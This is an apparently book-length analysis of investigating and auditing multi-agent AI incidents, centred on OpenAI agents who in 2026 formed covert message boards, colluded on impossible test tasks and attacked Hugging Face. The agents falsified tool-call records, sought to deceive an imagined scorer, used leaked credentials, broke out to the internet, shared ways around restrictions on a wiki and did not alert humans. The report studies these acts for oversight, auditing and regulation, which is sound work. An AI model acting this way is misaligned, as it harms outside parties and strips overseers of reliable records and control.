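The company could record the vectors, but they take up much more space than text. A message of 500 tokens takes up about 2 kilobytes as English text, while 500 vectors of this size take up 5 megabytes. The company could seal them in a hash chain like any other entry and prove later that nobody had changed them, but it would still not know what they meant. It could train a probe on them, but a probe detects only what its trainers had labelled examples of. It could also use a model to translate the vectors into text, then test the translation by sending it to the recipient in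 place of the vectors and checking whether the recipient acts the same way.

The loss matters most where one agent relies on what another tells it, and least where agents exchange a lot of intermediate work and someone can check the result independently, as with software that has to pass tests. The payment company would gain almost nothing by replacing R's one-line message at step 8 with vectors, since a sentence takes little compute to write, and on a payment of 48,000 euros it would lose the clearest evidence that R had claimed to have confirmed the number. A sensible rule would be to require text for every claim, instruction and approval that another agent will act on, and to allow vectors only for working material.

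## Reconstructing the message boards of OpenAI's agents in 2026

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 wrote to one another in text, and OpenAI had most of their messages and transcripts afterwards. Investigators of real incidents will seldom have better evidence, but important questions remained open. In a second case, outsiders found about 18,000 posts that agents had left on an old wiki, but had no transcripts.

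### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI was running the agents through ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. To prove that it got in, the agent retrieves a "flag", a short piece of data hidden inside. The task did not involve attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, and intended them to work alone. But they all installed software from the same internal package store, which became an unplanned communication channel because an agent could leave text there for others to find.

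Many agents had been given impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into using the specified weakness. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for ideas in the store. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. This figure comes from a language model that searched the transcripts for attacks on the company's systems and for clear preparations, such as looking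 for leaked credentials, so it includes agents that did little. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They held off submitting flags because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check. For several days, hundreds of agents looked for ways to deceive the scorer they imagined, and they attacked Hugging Face largely hoping to learn how it worked. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified weakness, so their coordination was collusion.

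### The signals OpenAI missed

Agents had used the store as a message board for two months before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first note, asking for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store; around this time, an internal team notices messages on the board and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the store |
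| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | The store fails under the agents' traffic; responders discover the intrusion and replace the store |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up new message boards |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
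| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion |

Almost eight weeks passed between the internal team's observation and the alert of 19 July. The responders of 27 June identified the improvised message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that it existed or why it mattered when the store failed a week later. The information had not reached the people who could have stopped the tests for good.

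In early July, the responders dealt with the problem they recognised, a compromised server. They closed the known holes and reported the flaw to the store's manufacturer, but did not address the agents' habit of looking for one another. OpenAI's planned changes suggest why they did not. The company is now defining which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, as well as which teams must take part and who may decide to pause a run. It notes that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

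OpenAI believes this habit came from training its models to work with other agents through an official tool, which they then generalised to improvised channels. When it later reviewed one of the research model's training runs, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication was roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with agents that should not have had it, had risen sharply. The model was also being trained while the first board was in use. Less than a day after the tests resumed, its agents found a new way to leave messages in the rebuilt store.

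OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. It does not say what the internal team did with its observation in May, or why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. The commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises the report for including no reasoning by employees and almost none by the models. In Bovens's terms, OpenAI has informed the public but has not yet justified the decision of 27 June. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

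### Matching messages with their writers

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which also studies AI risks. OpenAI let them examine the evidence on its premises for six days over three visits.

The investigators' first source was a copy of the board. It came from a part of the store with about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with the two letters the agents used to mark their messages. Most of these were fragments of files, which the agents had to cut into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post. After grouping the fragments, the investigators had about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages.

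The board did not reliably identify who had written a message, because agents made up the names they signed with and any agent could use any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had mistakenly posted under another's name and set off an action it had not intended. Some agents then started signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 had published keys and 429 messages carried valid signatures, but at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it.

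The investigators therefore needed their second source, the transcripts, to establish which agent wrote each message. They had to match each message on the board to an action in some agent's transcript. If another transcript showed an agent reading the message, they could also see what that agent did next. Lamport's ordering of events depends on this link between sending and receipt, but here the investigators had to restore it afterwards.

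On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for their writers in the transcripts. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they found the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for matches the search had missed, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

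For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main board. This brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators drew another 100 messages.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the probable writer, but not the action | 6 |
| Found no writer | 1 |

From a sample of 100, Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their collection wrote well over 95% of the messages (95% interval from about 95% to almost 100%) and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity on the board (95% interval from 86 to 97%). The test starts from messages on this board, so it cannot detect agents that used only other channels.

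The larger collection filled gaps and corrected mistakes. The investigators had taken the word PHASEONE, which appeared throughout the messages, for a phase of some project, but it was part of the name of an agent that had assigned much of the work. They did not learn until the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

### Reconstructing the times

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run, but not for the actions in between. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the time, for instance in the reply from a web server, and estimated the rest. If an agent saw the time Tₐ at step a and T_b at step b, the estimate for a step k between them is

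Tₖ = Tₐ + (T_b − Tₐ) · (k − a) / (b − a)

If an agent saw 14:00 at step 200 and 14:30 at step 260, the formula gives about 14:10 for step 220. The formula treats every step as equally long, so one slow command can make the estimate wrong.

To test the method, the investigators hid known times and estimated them from the known times around them. Over about 139,000 such cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to occur close together. Where known times were sparse, or near the start or end of a run, an estimate could be off by hours, and the worst in the test was off by about nine. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were off by at most a few minutes.

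Errors of a few minutes hardly affect a chart of hourly activity. They matter more when an investigator wants to know whether one agent copied another or had the same idea independently, a common problem with agents built on the same model. On the evening of 9 July, for example, an agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent did the same and described the mailbox in its reasoning as a convention it might introduce. The next day, an agent looked at someone else's new mailbox and wrote that it would adopt the convention. The messages alone would suggest that the practice spread from the first mailbox, but the transcripts suggest that two agents invented it separately and that copying came later.

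### How work passed from agent to agent

About ten hours after the main board opened, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger compute budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent, whose name began with PHASEONE, wrote in its reasoning that it should delegate the work instead of owning everything. It then sent hundreds of assignments to specific agents. While it was active, it made about 10% of all assignments on the board.

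The recipients often passed part of their work on to other agents. In a random sample of 30 runs, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could be from about 15 to 49%, or roughly 180 to 590 of the 1,200 agents. The investigators could trace these chains only because they had both the messages and the transcripts of the agents that received them.

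Some assignments required an agent to risk its own task. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to carry out experiments that might end their runs. One agent promised to take part in such an experiment, then tried to delay it. Another urged it to keep its word, saying the result would save hundreds of others. The first agent decided in its reasoning to go ahead, but Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it did.

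The agents also developed rules for stopping one another, but these did not always work. One agent asked on the board whether it could email the owner of a restricted dataset from an account it had no right to use. Another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first appears to have dropped the idea. But an agent with a riskier plan announced that it would proceed unless somebody objected, waited about 40 seconds and went ahead.

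The attack on Hugging Face began without an order from the coordinator. On 9 July, the founder noticed a restricted dataset on the site and asked the board whether anyone had credentials. The next day, an agent found some that users had exposed on the internet and shared them. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to make one of the company's servers disclose private data. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of agents abandoned their other projects. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours by then, more than 90% joined in. The coordinator assigned some tasks once the attack was under way, but other agents led it.

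Methods that look for one decisive step don't fit this sequence well. The correction rule might select the founder's request for credentials, but only if no other agent would have made a similar request, and nobody can now rerun those five days to find out. Once the second agent had posted the method, stopping any single attacker would probably have made little difference, because hundreds of others could continue. Closing the channel or stopping the tests would have made a difference, and those decisions were up to people at OpenAI.

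### The reasons the agents gave

Analysts based on GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July, and labelled the reasons they found, allowing several per agent.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
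| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Because another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the software under attack in the test | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter of these agents cited an assignment, so most apparently joined without a direct order after reading about the attack. Delegation explains the growth of the earlier projects better than it explains the sudden rush to Hugging Face.

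The analysts judged that about 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30% were mainly trying to get solutions or transcripts, but OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the solutions. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, though they may differ less than they seem to. An agent could seek another agent's transcript for the answer or for clues about the scoring, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels closely.

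Many agents recognised that they were breaking the rules. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found that agents frequently said the behaviour was unintended, and found no agent that concluded the attack was part of its task. One agent noted that attacking outside infrastructure was out of scope and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused or limited what they did.

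A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. They wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it. Others raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if it had authority over the matter. OpenAI could not have relied on any of the 1,200 agents to report the others.

All of this depends on the agents' chains of thought, which may not be faithful. But here the reasoning may have been more reliable than the record of tool calls. The agents worked hard to falsify their recorded actions, but they seemed to assume that the scorer would not read their reasoning, and the investigators found no attempts to falsify it. The investigators could therefore use the reasoning to identify false tool calls.

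### What the investigation could not settle

Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. Some ended too early. In others, the agent's sandbox had reverted to an earlier state, erasing what had happened since, and the agent lost its memory of that period too. One agent found messages on the board under its own name and wrote that it did not remember sending them.

Agents also communicated outside the main board. About five hours before it started, they had used another part of the store for the same purpose. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through the store, a figure the investigators found plausible but did not check carefully. Some agents exchanged files through outside services, including Hugging Face itself. Scans of the transcripts suggest that these other channels carried a small minority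 of the communication.

The copy of the main board dates from 20 July. On 19 July, agents had again gained administrator control of the system that ran the store, so they could have changed or deleted messages. The investigators found only failed attempts to do this in the earlier transcripts, but they had no transcripts from 19 July.

Falsified tool calls are a more direct threat to the evidence. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained entries that did not match what had happened. The falsifications the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. But their search missed some cases they already knew of, and more skilful falsifications would be harder to find.

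OpenAI states that none of the manipulations it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. This seems to contradict the 96 cases, but both could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from the one the investigators received. Neither report explains whether they do. The reports also differ on the agent that searched for Hugging Face credentials on 10 July. Wijk and colleagues write that it found two that worked, while OpenAI counts 14.

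The investigation's biggest weakness was that AI did most of the reading. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and a person would need about 150 hours to read one of three million tokens. The investigators therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise the transcripts, and read selected passages themselves. This cost about $400,000 in computing credits. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were often hard to follow. In one case it missed a large part of the data for a chart, and in another it reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The investigators did not notice some of the errors for a while, and expect that others remain.

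The analysts also tended to side with the agents they were studying. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and described the change as harmless. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first may have been too harsh, because the agent had obtained approval from the message board.

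GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the two models involved in the incident. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed. A model from another developer would have been a useful check on at least part of the work. Still, three people could not have examined this much material in six days without AI. Some findings also depend less on the AI than others. Anyone with access to the data can count the messages or check that a message matches a transcript, but the agents' motives are much more a matter of interpretation.

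### The posts on the wiki

The second set of messages came from agents with a different task, which was to look up facts on the web in several timed rounds, usually five. An agent might have 15 minutes for the first question and then, after a long break, about a minute for each of the others. Knowing the later questions in advance would have helped greatly, and many agents received questions that others had already answered.

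The agents were supposed to read the internet but not write to it. They found a way to write anyway, on a German-language wiki that people had edited only about 20 times in ten years. They began posting there on 24 May, and at first they posted mostly lists of useful links. On 16 June they started to coordinate on a large scale. Over the next week they made about 13,000 edits, asking for answers, pooling results and sharing ways around their restrictions. One agent noticed that the site's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup whose name began with ZZZ.

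The people who found the posts published them with an analysis on their own site, collusion.wiki. They had no access to OpenAI's records, so they had to infer where the agents came from.

| Evidence | What it suggests | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agents used names such as "OpenAIResearcher" | OpenAI's models | Anyone can choose a name |
| 98.5% of about 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud | OpenAI, which runs many models there | Azure has many other customers |
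| Minutes after an edit, requests for the same page usually came from addresses that OpenAI lists for its web-reading tool | OpenAI's models | A customer was using the models |
| Visitors from 13 addresses registered to OpenAI viewed the pages from 21 June, and the agents stopped on 22 June | OpenAI was running the agents | OpenAI noticed a customer's agents and blocked them |
| The agents used more than 3,700 names over six weeks | OpenAI was running the agents | A customer with a lot of money |
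| The agents tried attacks that OpenAI's safeguards for customers would probably have blocked | OpenAI was running the agents | The safeguards failed |

The first three rows concern which models the agents used, and the last three concern who was running them. The evidence that the agents used OpenAI's models is strong, mainly because of the third row. Someone who wanted to frame OpenAI could copy its names and rent machines from Microsoft, but could not easily send requests from the addresses of OpenAI's tool without using its models. The evidence that OpenAI itself was running the agents is weaker, because each piece also fits an unusually large customer. Taken together, though, the scale of the activity, the kind of task and the sudden stop make an internal run much more likely.

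collusion.wiki notes that the August reports on the Hugging Face incident do not explicitly mention the wiki, and considers these agents distinct from the ones that attacked the company. OpenAI does describe the same kind of behaviour. To illustrate what it found in training, it gives a made-up message, left on a shared page, in which an agent offers the answer to one numbered question and asks for the answer to another.

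### What each kind of access could establish

| Question | Messages and transcripts, Hugging Face case | Messages and visits to the site, wiki case |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote a message? | The action that wrote it, for 93 of 100 | A made-up name and a network address |
| Did another agent act on it? | Often visible in the reader's transcript | Visible only if the reader posted about it |
| What reasons did the agents give? | Those in their chains of thought | Only those they posted |
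| When did it happen? | Usually within minutes, sometimes hours out | At the time the site recorded |
| How much is missing? | Estimated from a random sample | Unknown |
| Who can check the findings? | Only people OpenAI admits | Anyone who downloads the posts |

The transcripts helped most in determining whether one agent had influenced another. On the wiki, an agent might post an answer and another might later submit the same one. The site's records show that OpenAI's tool fetched pages, with 380,901 requests in June alone, but not which agent read them or whether it used them. Similarly, without the transcripts, the investigators of the Hugging Face case could have counted the coordinator's assignments, but could not have established that 9 of 30 agents had received work that traced back to it.

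The outsiders had some advantages. The wiki's server recorded the time of each edit, so they could see that one agent claimed to have used a trick 14 minutes after another had posted it. The dates in the agents' names would have misled the outsiders, because those dates were apparently random. The wiki also belonged to somebody else, so its records were harder for the agents to alter than those of a store they controlled. But the site had not kept every short edit, so some deleted pages are lost, and nobody outside OpenAI can estimate how much the agents said elsewhere.

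The outsiders published nearly all the posts, after removing personal information, and invited others to analyse them. Readers of the METR and Redwood investigation cannot repeat its searches. They have to trust what the investigators selected and, for some of the agents' reasoning, a paraphrase, because OpenAI limited how much the investigators could quote.

Neither set of records is enough to explain what OpenAI's staff did. If collusion.wiki has identified the visitors correctly, employees were reading agents' messages on the wiki on 21 June, six days before on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue. To find out whether anyone had told the on-call staff about the messages, an investigator would need OpenAI's internal messages and interviews with the people who made the decision. METR and Redwood had agreed that their investigation would not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards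 or OpenAI's own investigation.

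## Who audits, with what access and under what legal duty

An investigator who wants OpenAI's internal messages about the decision of 27 June needs either OpenAI's permission or a legal power to demand them. The payment company can examine its own systems freely, but it likewise needs a contract or a court order to see the log that R's developer keeps.

### What an audit consists of

An audit compares evidence about someone's conduct with a standard and reports the result to people who rely on it. It also needs a question to answer and some degree of independence. For the payment company, the question might be whether C opened the supplier register before every approval in March. The standard is the company's rule that C must do so, and the evidence is C's log and the register's record of who opened it. The auditor's independence depends on who chooses and pays them and who can stop them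 from publishing.

The standard for passing an audit matters as much as the evidence. If the company checked only whether the money reached the right accounts, C could pass without having opened the register.

| | Audit by the developer | Audit by an invited outsider | Audit by an authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | The developer | The two sides, by agreement | The authority, within its legal powers |
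| What the auditor can see | Everything the developer kept | What the developer agrees to show | What the law allows the authority to demand |
| Who decides what to publish | The developer | The two sides, by agreement | The authority, within the law |
| Main weakness | The developer judges itself | The developer can refuse or withdraw | The authority may lack expertise or jurisdiction |

In 2026, OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face incident itself and invited METR and Redwood to examine part of it. The same year, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can compel companies to hand over documents, opened an industry-wide probe of AI developers.

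The standard is often missing from such inquiries. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of their models are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. There is also no settled method for measuring that risk. She therefore wants outsiders to focus first on producing and publishing evidence, as scientists do, and thinks standards can follow. Her argument is convincing for a question as broad as whether a model is safe. It applies less to a narrow rule, such as a ban on messages between agents in a particular test, which an auditor can already check against a good log.

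### Finding one message in a thousand

Suppose one message in every 1,000 matters to the inquiry. If an auditor reads n messages chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them matters is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If one message in 1,000 matters, an auditor who reads 100 messages at random has about a 10% chance of finding one that does, and an auditor who reads 3,000 has about a 95% chance. An auditor who reads 3,000 and finds nothing can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than one message in 1,000 matters. On a board with 70,000 messages, almost 70 could still matter.

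Random samples are good for estimating how common something is, or how much of a record is missing, but are a poor way to find rare events. Anthropic's search for break-ins by its Claude models, described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), eventually covered about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents. If each incident had occupied a single transcript, a random sample would have needed about 254 million transcripts to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

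Investigators therefore search for particular signs, and use AI models to read what the search finds. Anthropic first used an AI-run search to assemble roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It scanned them and reported three incidents in July. But the search had missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic found this set in August while gathering material for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, which reviewers could not have found in the first collection.

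The second, much wider search first scanned the 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. This flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding all four is encouraging but weak evidence that the scan misses little. A scan that detected only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. Anthropic already knew what these four looked like, and an incident that left none of the signs used in the first stage would never have reached Claude.

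An auditor can measure an AI reviewer's errors more precisely. Suppose the reviewer reads 100,000 messages, of which 100 matter. It flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. People then have 1,089 flagged messages to read instead of 100,000, but only 90 of the flagged messages matter. Checking them all by hand will reveal the false alarms.

The ten missed messages are harder to find because they are among almost 99,000 that the reviewer dismissed. The auditor would have to read about 26,000 of these at random to have a 95% chance of finding one. Planting messages already known to be important takes less work. If the reviewer finds 180 of 200 planted messages, it probably detects between 85 and 94% of messages like them, but real ones may be harder to recognise than those the auditor thought of.

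Another method uses two reviewers. Suppose one finds 60 important messages, the other finds 50, and 40 appear on both lists. If their errors are independent, the estimated total is

60 · 50 / 40 = 75

If two reviewers search separately for relevant messages, an auditor can use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many they both missed. If one finds 50, the other finds 60, and 40 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 50 × 60 / 40 = 75. Together they found 70, so about five are probably missing. This estimate can be too low when the reviewers are two copies of the same model, because they will tend to find the same easy messages and miss the same hard ones. If 48 messages appeared on both lists, the formula would give a total of 62.5 against 62 found, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that almost nothing was missing.

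None of these methods deals fully with a reviewer that deliberately misleads the auditor, because the reviewer might recognise the planted messages. The Hugging Face investigation relied so heavily on AI that one investigator half-seriously called it a "slop-vestigation". Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, had no strong reason to expect sabotage by the AI models that helped him, but doubts this will remain true.

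### What METR asked for and what OpenAI agreed to

On 28 July 2026, the day before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log every case in which an agent acts against its users' or developers' intentions, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. It wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly.

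Investigators would first establish which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. They would also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for causes in training and assess whether the developer's planned remedies address them. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data and training again to see whether the behaviour changes. This is the same idea as rerunning a trajectory with one step changed, but applied to training.

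| Access in METR's proposal | Terms of the investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol was available, but the main research model was not |
| See complete transcripts or environments | OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts, on request and in stages |
| Interview staff | The investigators spoke with nine researchers in some depth |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Training was out of scope |
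| Take weeks or months for a full investigation | The investigators spent six days on the premises |

The comparison is a little unfair, because METR had also proposed narrower first investigations to establish basic facts quickly, and the work at OpenAI was openly one of these. But that narrow investigation could not show how the behaviour arose, so it still matters that nobody outside OpenAI has done a fuller one for this incident.

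OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues agreed with the company on seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. That was a reasonable question, and the impossible tasks turned out to matter a good deal. But the agreement left out whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, even though OpenAI had described unauthorised message boards going back to May.

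The investigators could not query the main model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated, encrypted and restricted the model, and that even its own researchers could not use it. These measures preserved the model and reduced the danger from it, but ruled out the most direct way to learn what it would do in slightly different circumstances.

METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free computing credits for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also raised the investigators' processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third, and switched off filters that had been blocking cybersecurity work. The investigators could not have read the evidence without this support, so they depended on OpenAI for their tools as well as their data.

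METR and Redwood could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The two sides tried to agree on wording that would tell readers where something was missing, and the report opens with a statement that OpenAI made no further redactions important to the conclusions. One redaction removed details of how the main model had been trained and used. OpenAI also limited the public report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100.

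### Whether these terms allow independence

Some readers did not consider the report independent, because OpenAI controlled the scope and the redactions, and METR would need OpenAI's goodwill to investigate the next incident. Others said that the investigation was too short and the team too small. Some compared the arrangement with air accident investigation in the United States, where the National Transportation Safety Board has a legal mandate and can issue subpoenas. Airlines and manufacturers help with its investigations, but they cannot set the dates or edit the report.

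The investigators acknowledge part of this in a footnote, where they write that METR relies on good working relationships with companies and does not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. They had this in mind while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, and it affected some of their judgment calls. OpenAI's feedback also led them to change the report's structure, emphasis and tone, but they stand by their substantive claims. They also praise OpenAI for its openness during a difficult period.

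Though honest, this answer confirms that the pressure was real. Readers can check whether the text supports its conclusions, but not which true and relevant findings it would have emphasized more if the authors had not needed to return.

To their credit, the investigators used what leverage they had. Their first two reports to OpenAI pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied more, including a thousand more transcripts. It probably would not have done so if it had wanted only reassurance. The published report also includes much that embarrasses the company.

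Cotra's more general defence is for evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders then have to trust that the evaluators are not lying, but not that every difficult judgment was right. Publication also lets readers compare evaluators and makes it harder for a company to benefit from hiring a friendly one. She thinks the Hugging Face report went a long way towards this, although it included neither the prompts given to the AI analysts nor the code. Omitting the prompts is serious because those analysts did so much of the reading, and another team would need the prompts to test whether different wording changes the findings about the agents' motives.

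### Outsiders with an employee's access

Anthropic announced a different arrangement in October 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the material and publish reasoned conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

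METR may publish without prior approval, though Anthropic can still remove certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR can then describe in general terms what Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. These terms are better than those at OpenAI in August because Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, cannot redact information merely because it is not public.

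UA.News describes a three-level system for Anthropic's evaluators. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. By mid-October, METR was the only evaluator at the top level.

An assessment that METR published in November shows how the terms of an audit can affect what the auditor publishes. The agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk.

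Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot," in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and help others go faster, increasing the very risks METR is worried about. He may well be right, but a company could make the same redactions for a legitimate reason or a merely convenient one, and readers cannot tell which.

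METR could disagree with Anthropic despite the right to redact. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Money and staff also limit evaluators' independence. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay its evaluator Accenture directly, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators embedded in a company should have no other significant business with it.

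Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that six people can do the job. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he disputes Anthropic's comparison of its evaluators to the examiners regulators station in large banks. Banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects six people with employee-level access to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents that employees see. Bank examiners also work for a regulator, so a bank cannot dismiss them.

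### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in certain products that already need safety checks, and AI used for purposes the Act lists, such as selecting job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness. Paying suppliers is not on the list, so these duties would probably not apply to R, B and C. They would apply if the same three agents read, ranked and checked job applications.

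| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, who develops the system or has it developed | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, who uses the system | Monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities |
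| 73 | The provider | Report serious incidents to the national authority |

Other laws, especially those on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. Six months is not very long for investigating agents. In August, Anthropic found its fourth incident, which came from a test run in January. A company that kept such logs for only six months would have deleted them by then.

A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 73, the provider must report the incident as soon as it has established a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due within 15 days of the provider becoming aware of the incident, but within ten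 days for a death and within two days for a widespread incident or disruption of critical infrastructure.

The provider can send an incomplete report before it knows which agent took the decisive step, then continue investigating. But until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This protects evidence that an engineer rushing to repair C might otherwise destroy.

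These duties do not yet apply. Most were due to begin in August 2026 under the Act, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to the National Law Review (2026), the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act does not mention messages between agents. Article 12 requires a log to record events relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the system after its release and supervising its use. If R told B that an applicant had no degree, and B therefore ranked the applicant last, the message would surely be relevant. But a provider could argue that recording B's final ranking is enough. Article 12 sets out specific contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the times of use and the data that produced a match. Nothing requires an identifier that links R's message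 to what B did with it, which is consistent with the gap Raza and colleagues found.

The words "under its control" further limit the duty when several firms supply the agents, because the provider of the hiring system may not control R's log. Article 25 helps by requiring a written agreement between the provider and its suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The provider could use this agreement to demand R's messages, but it would have to include that term before the incident and know which suppliers its system will use.

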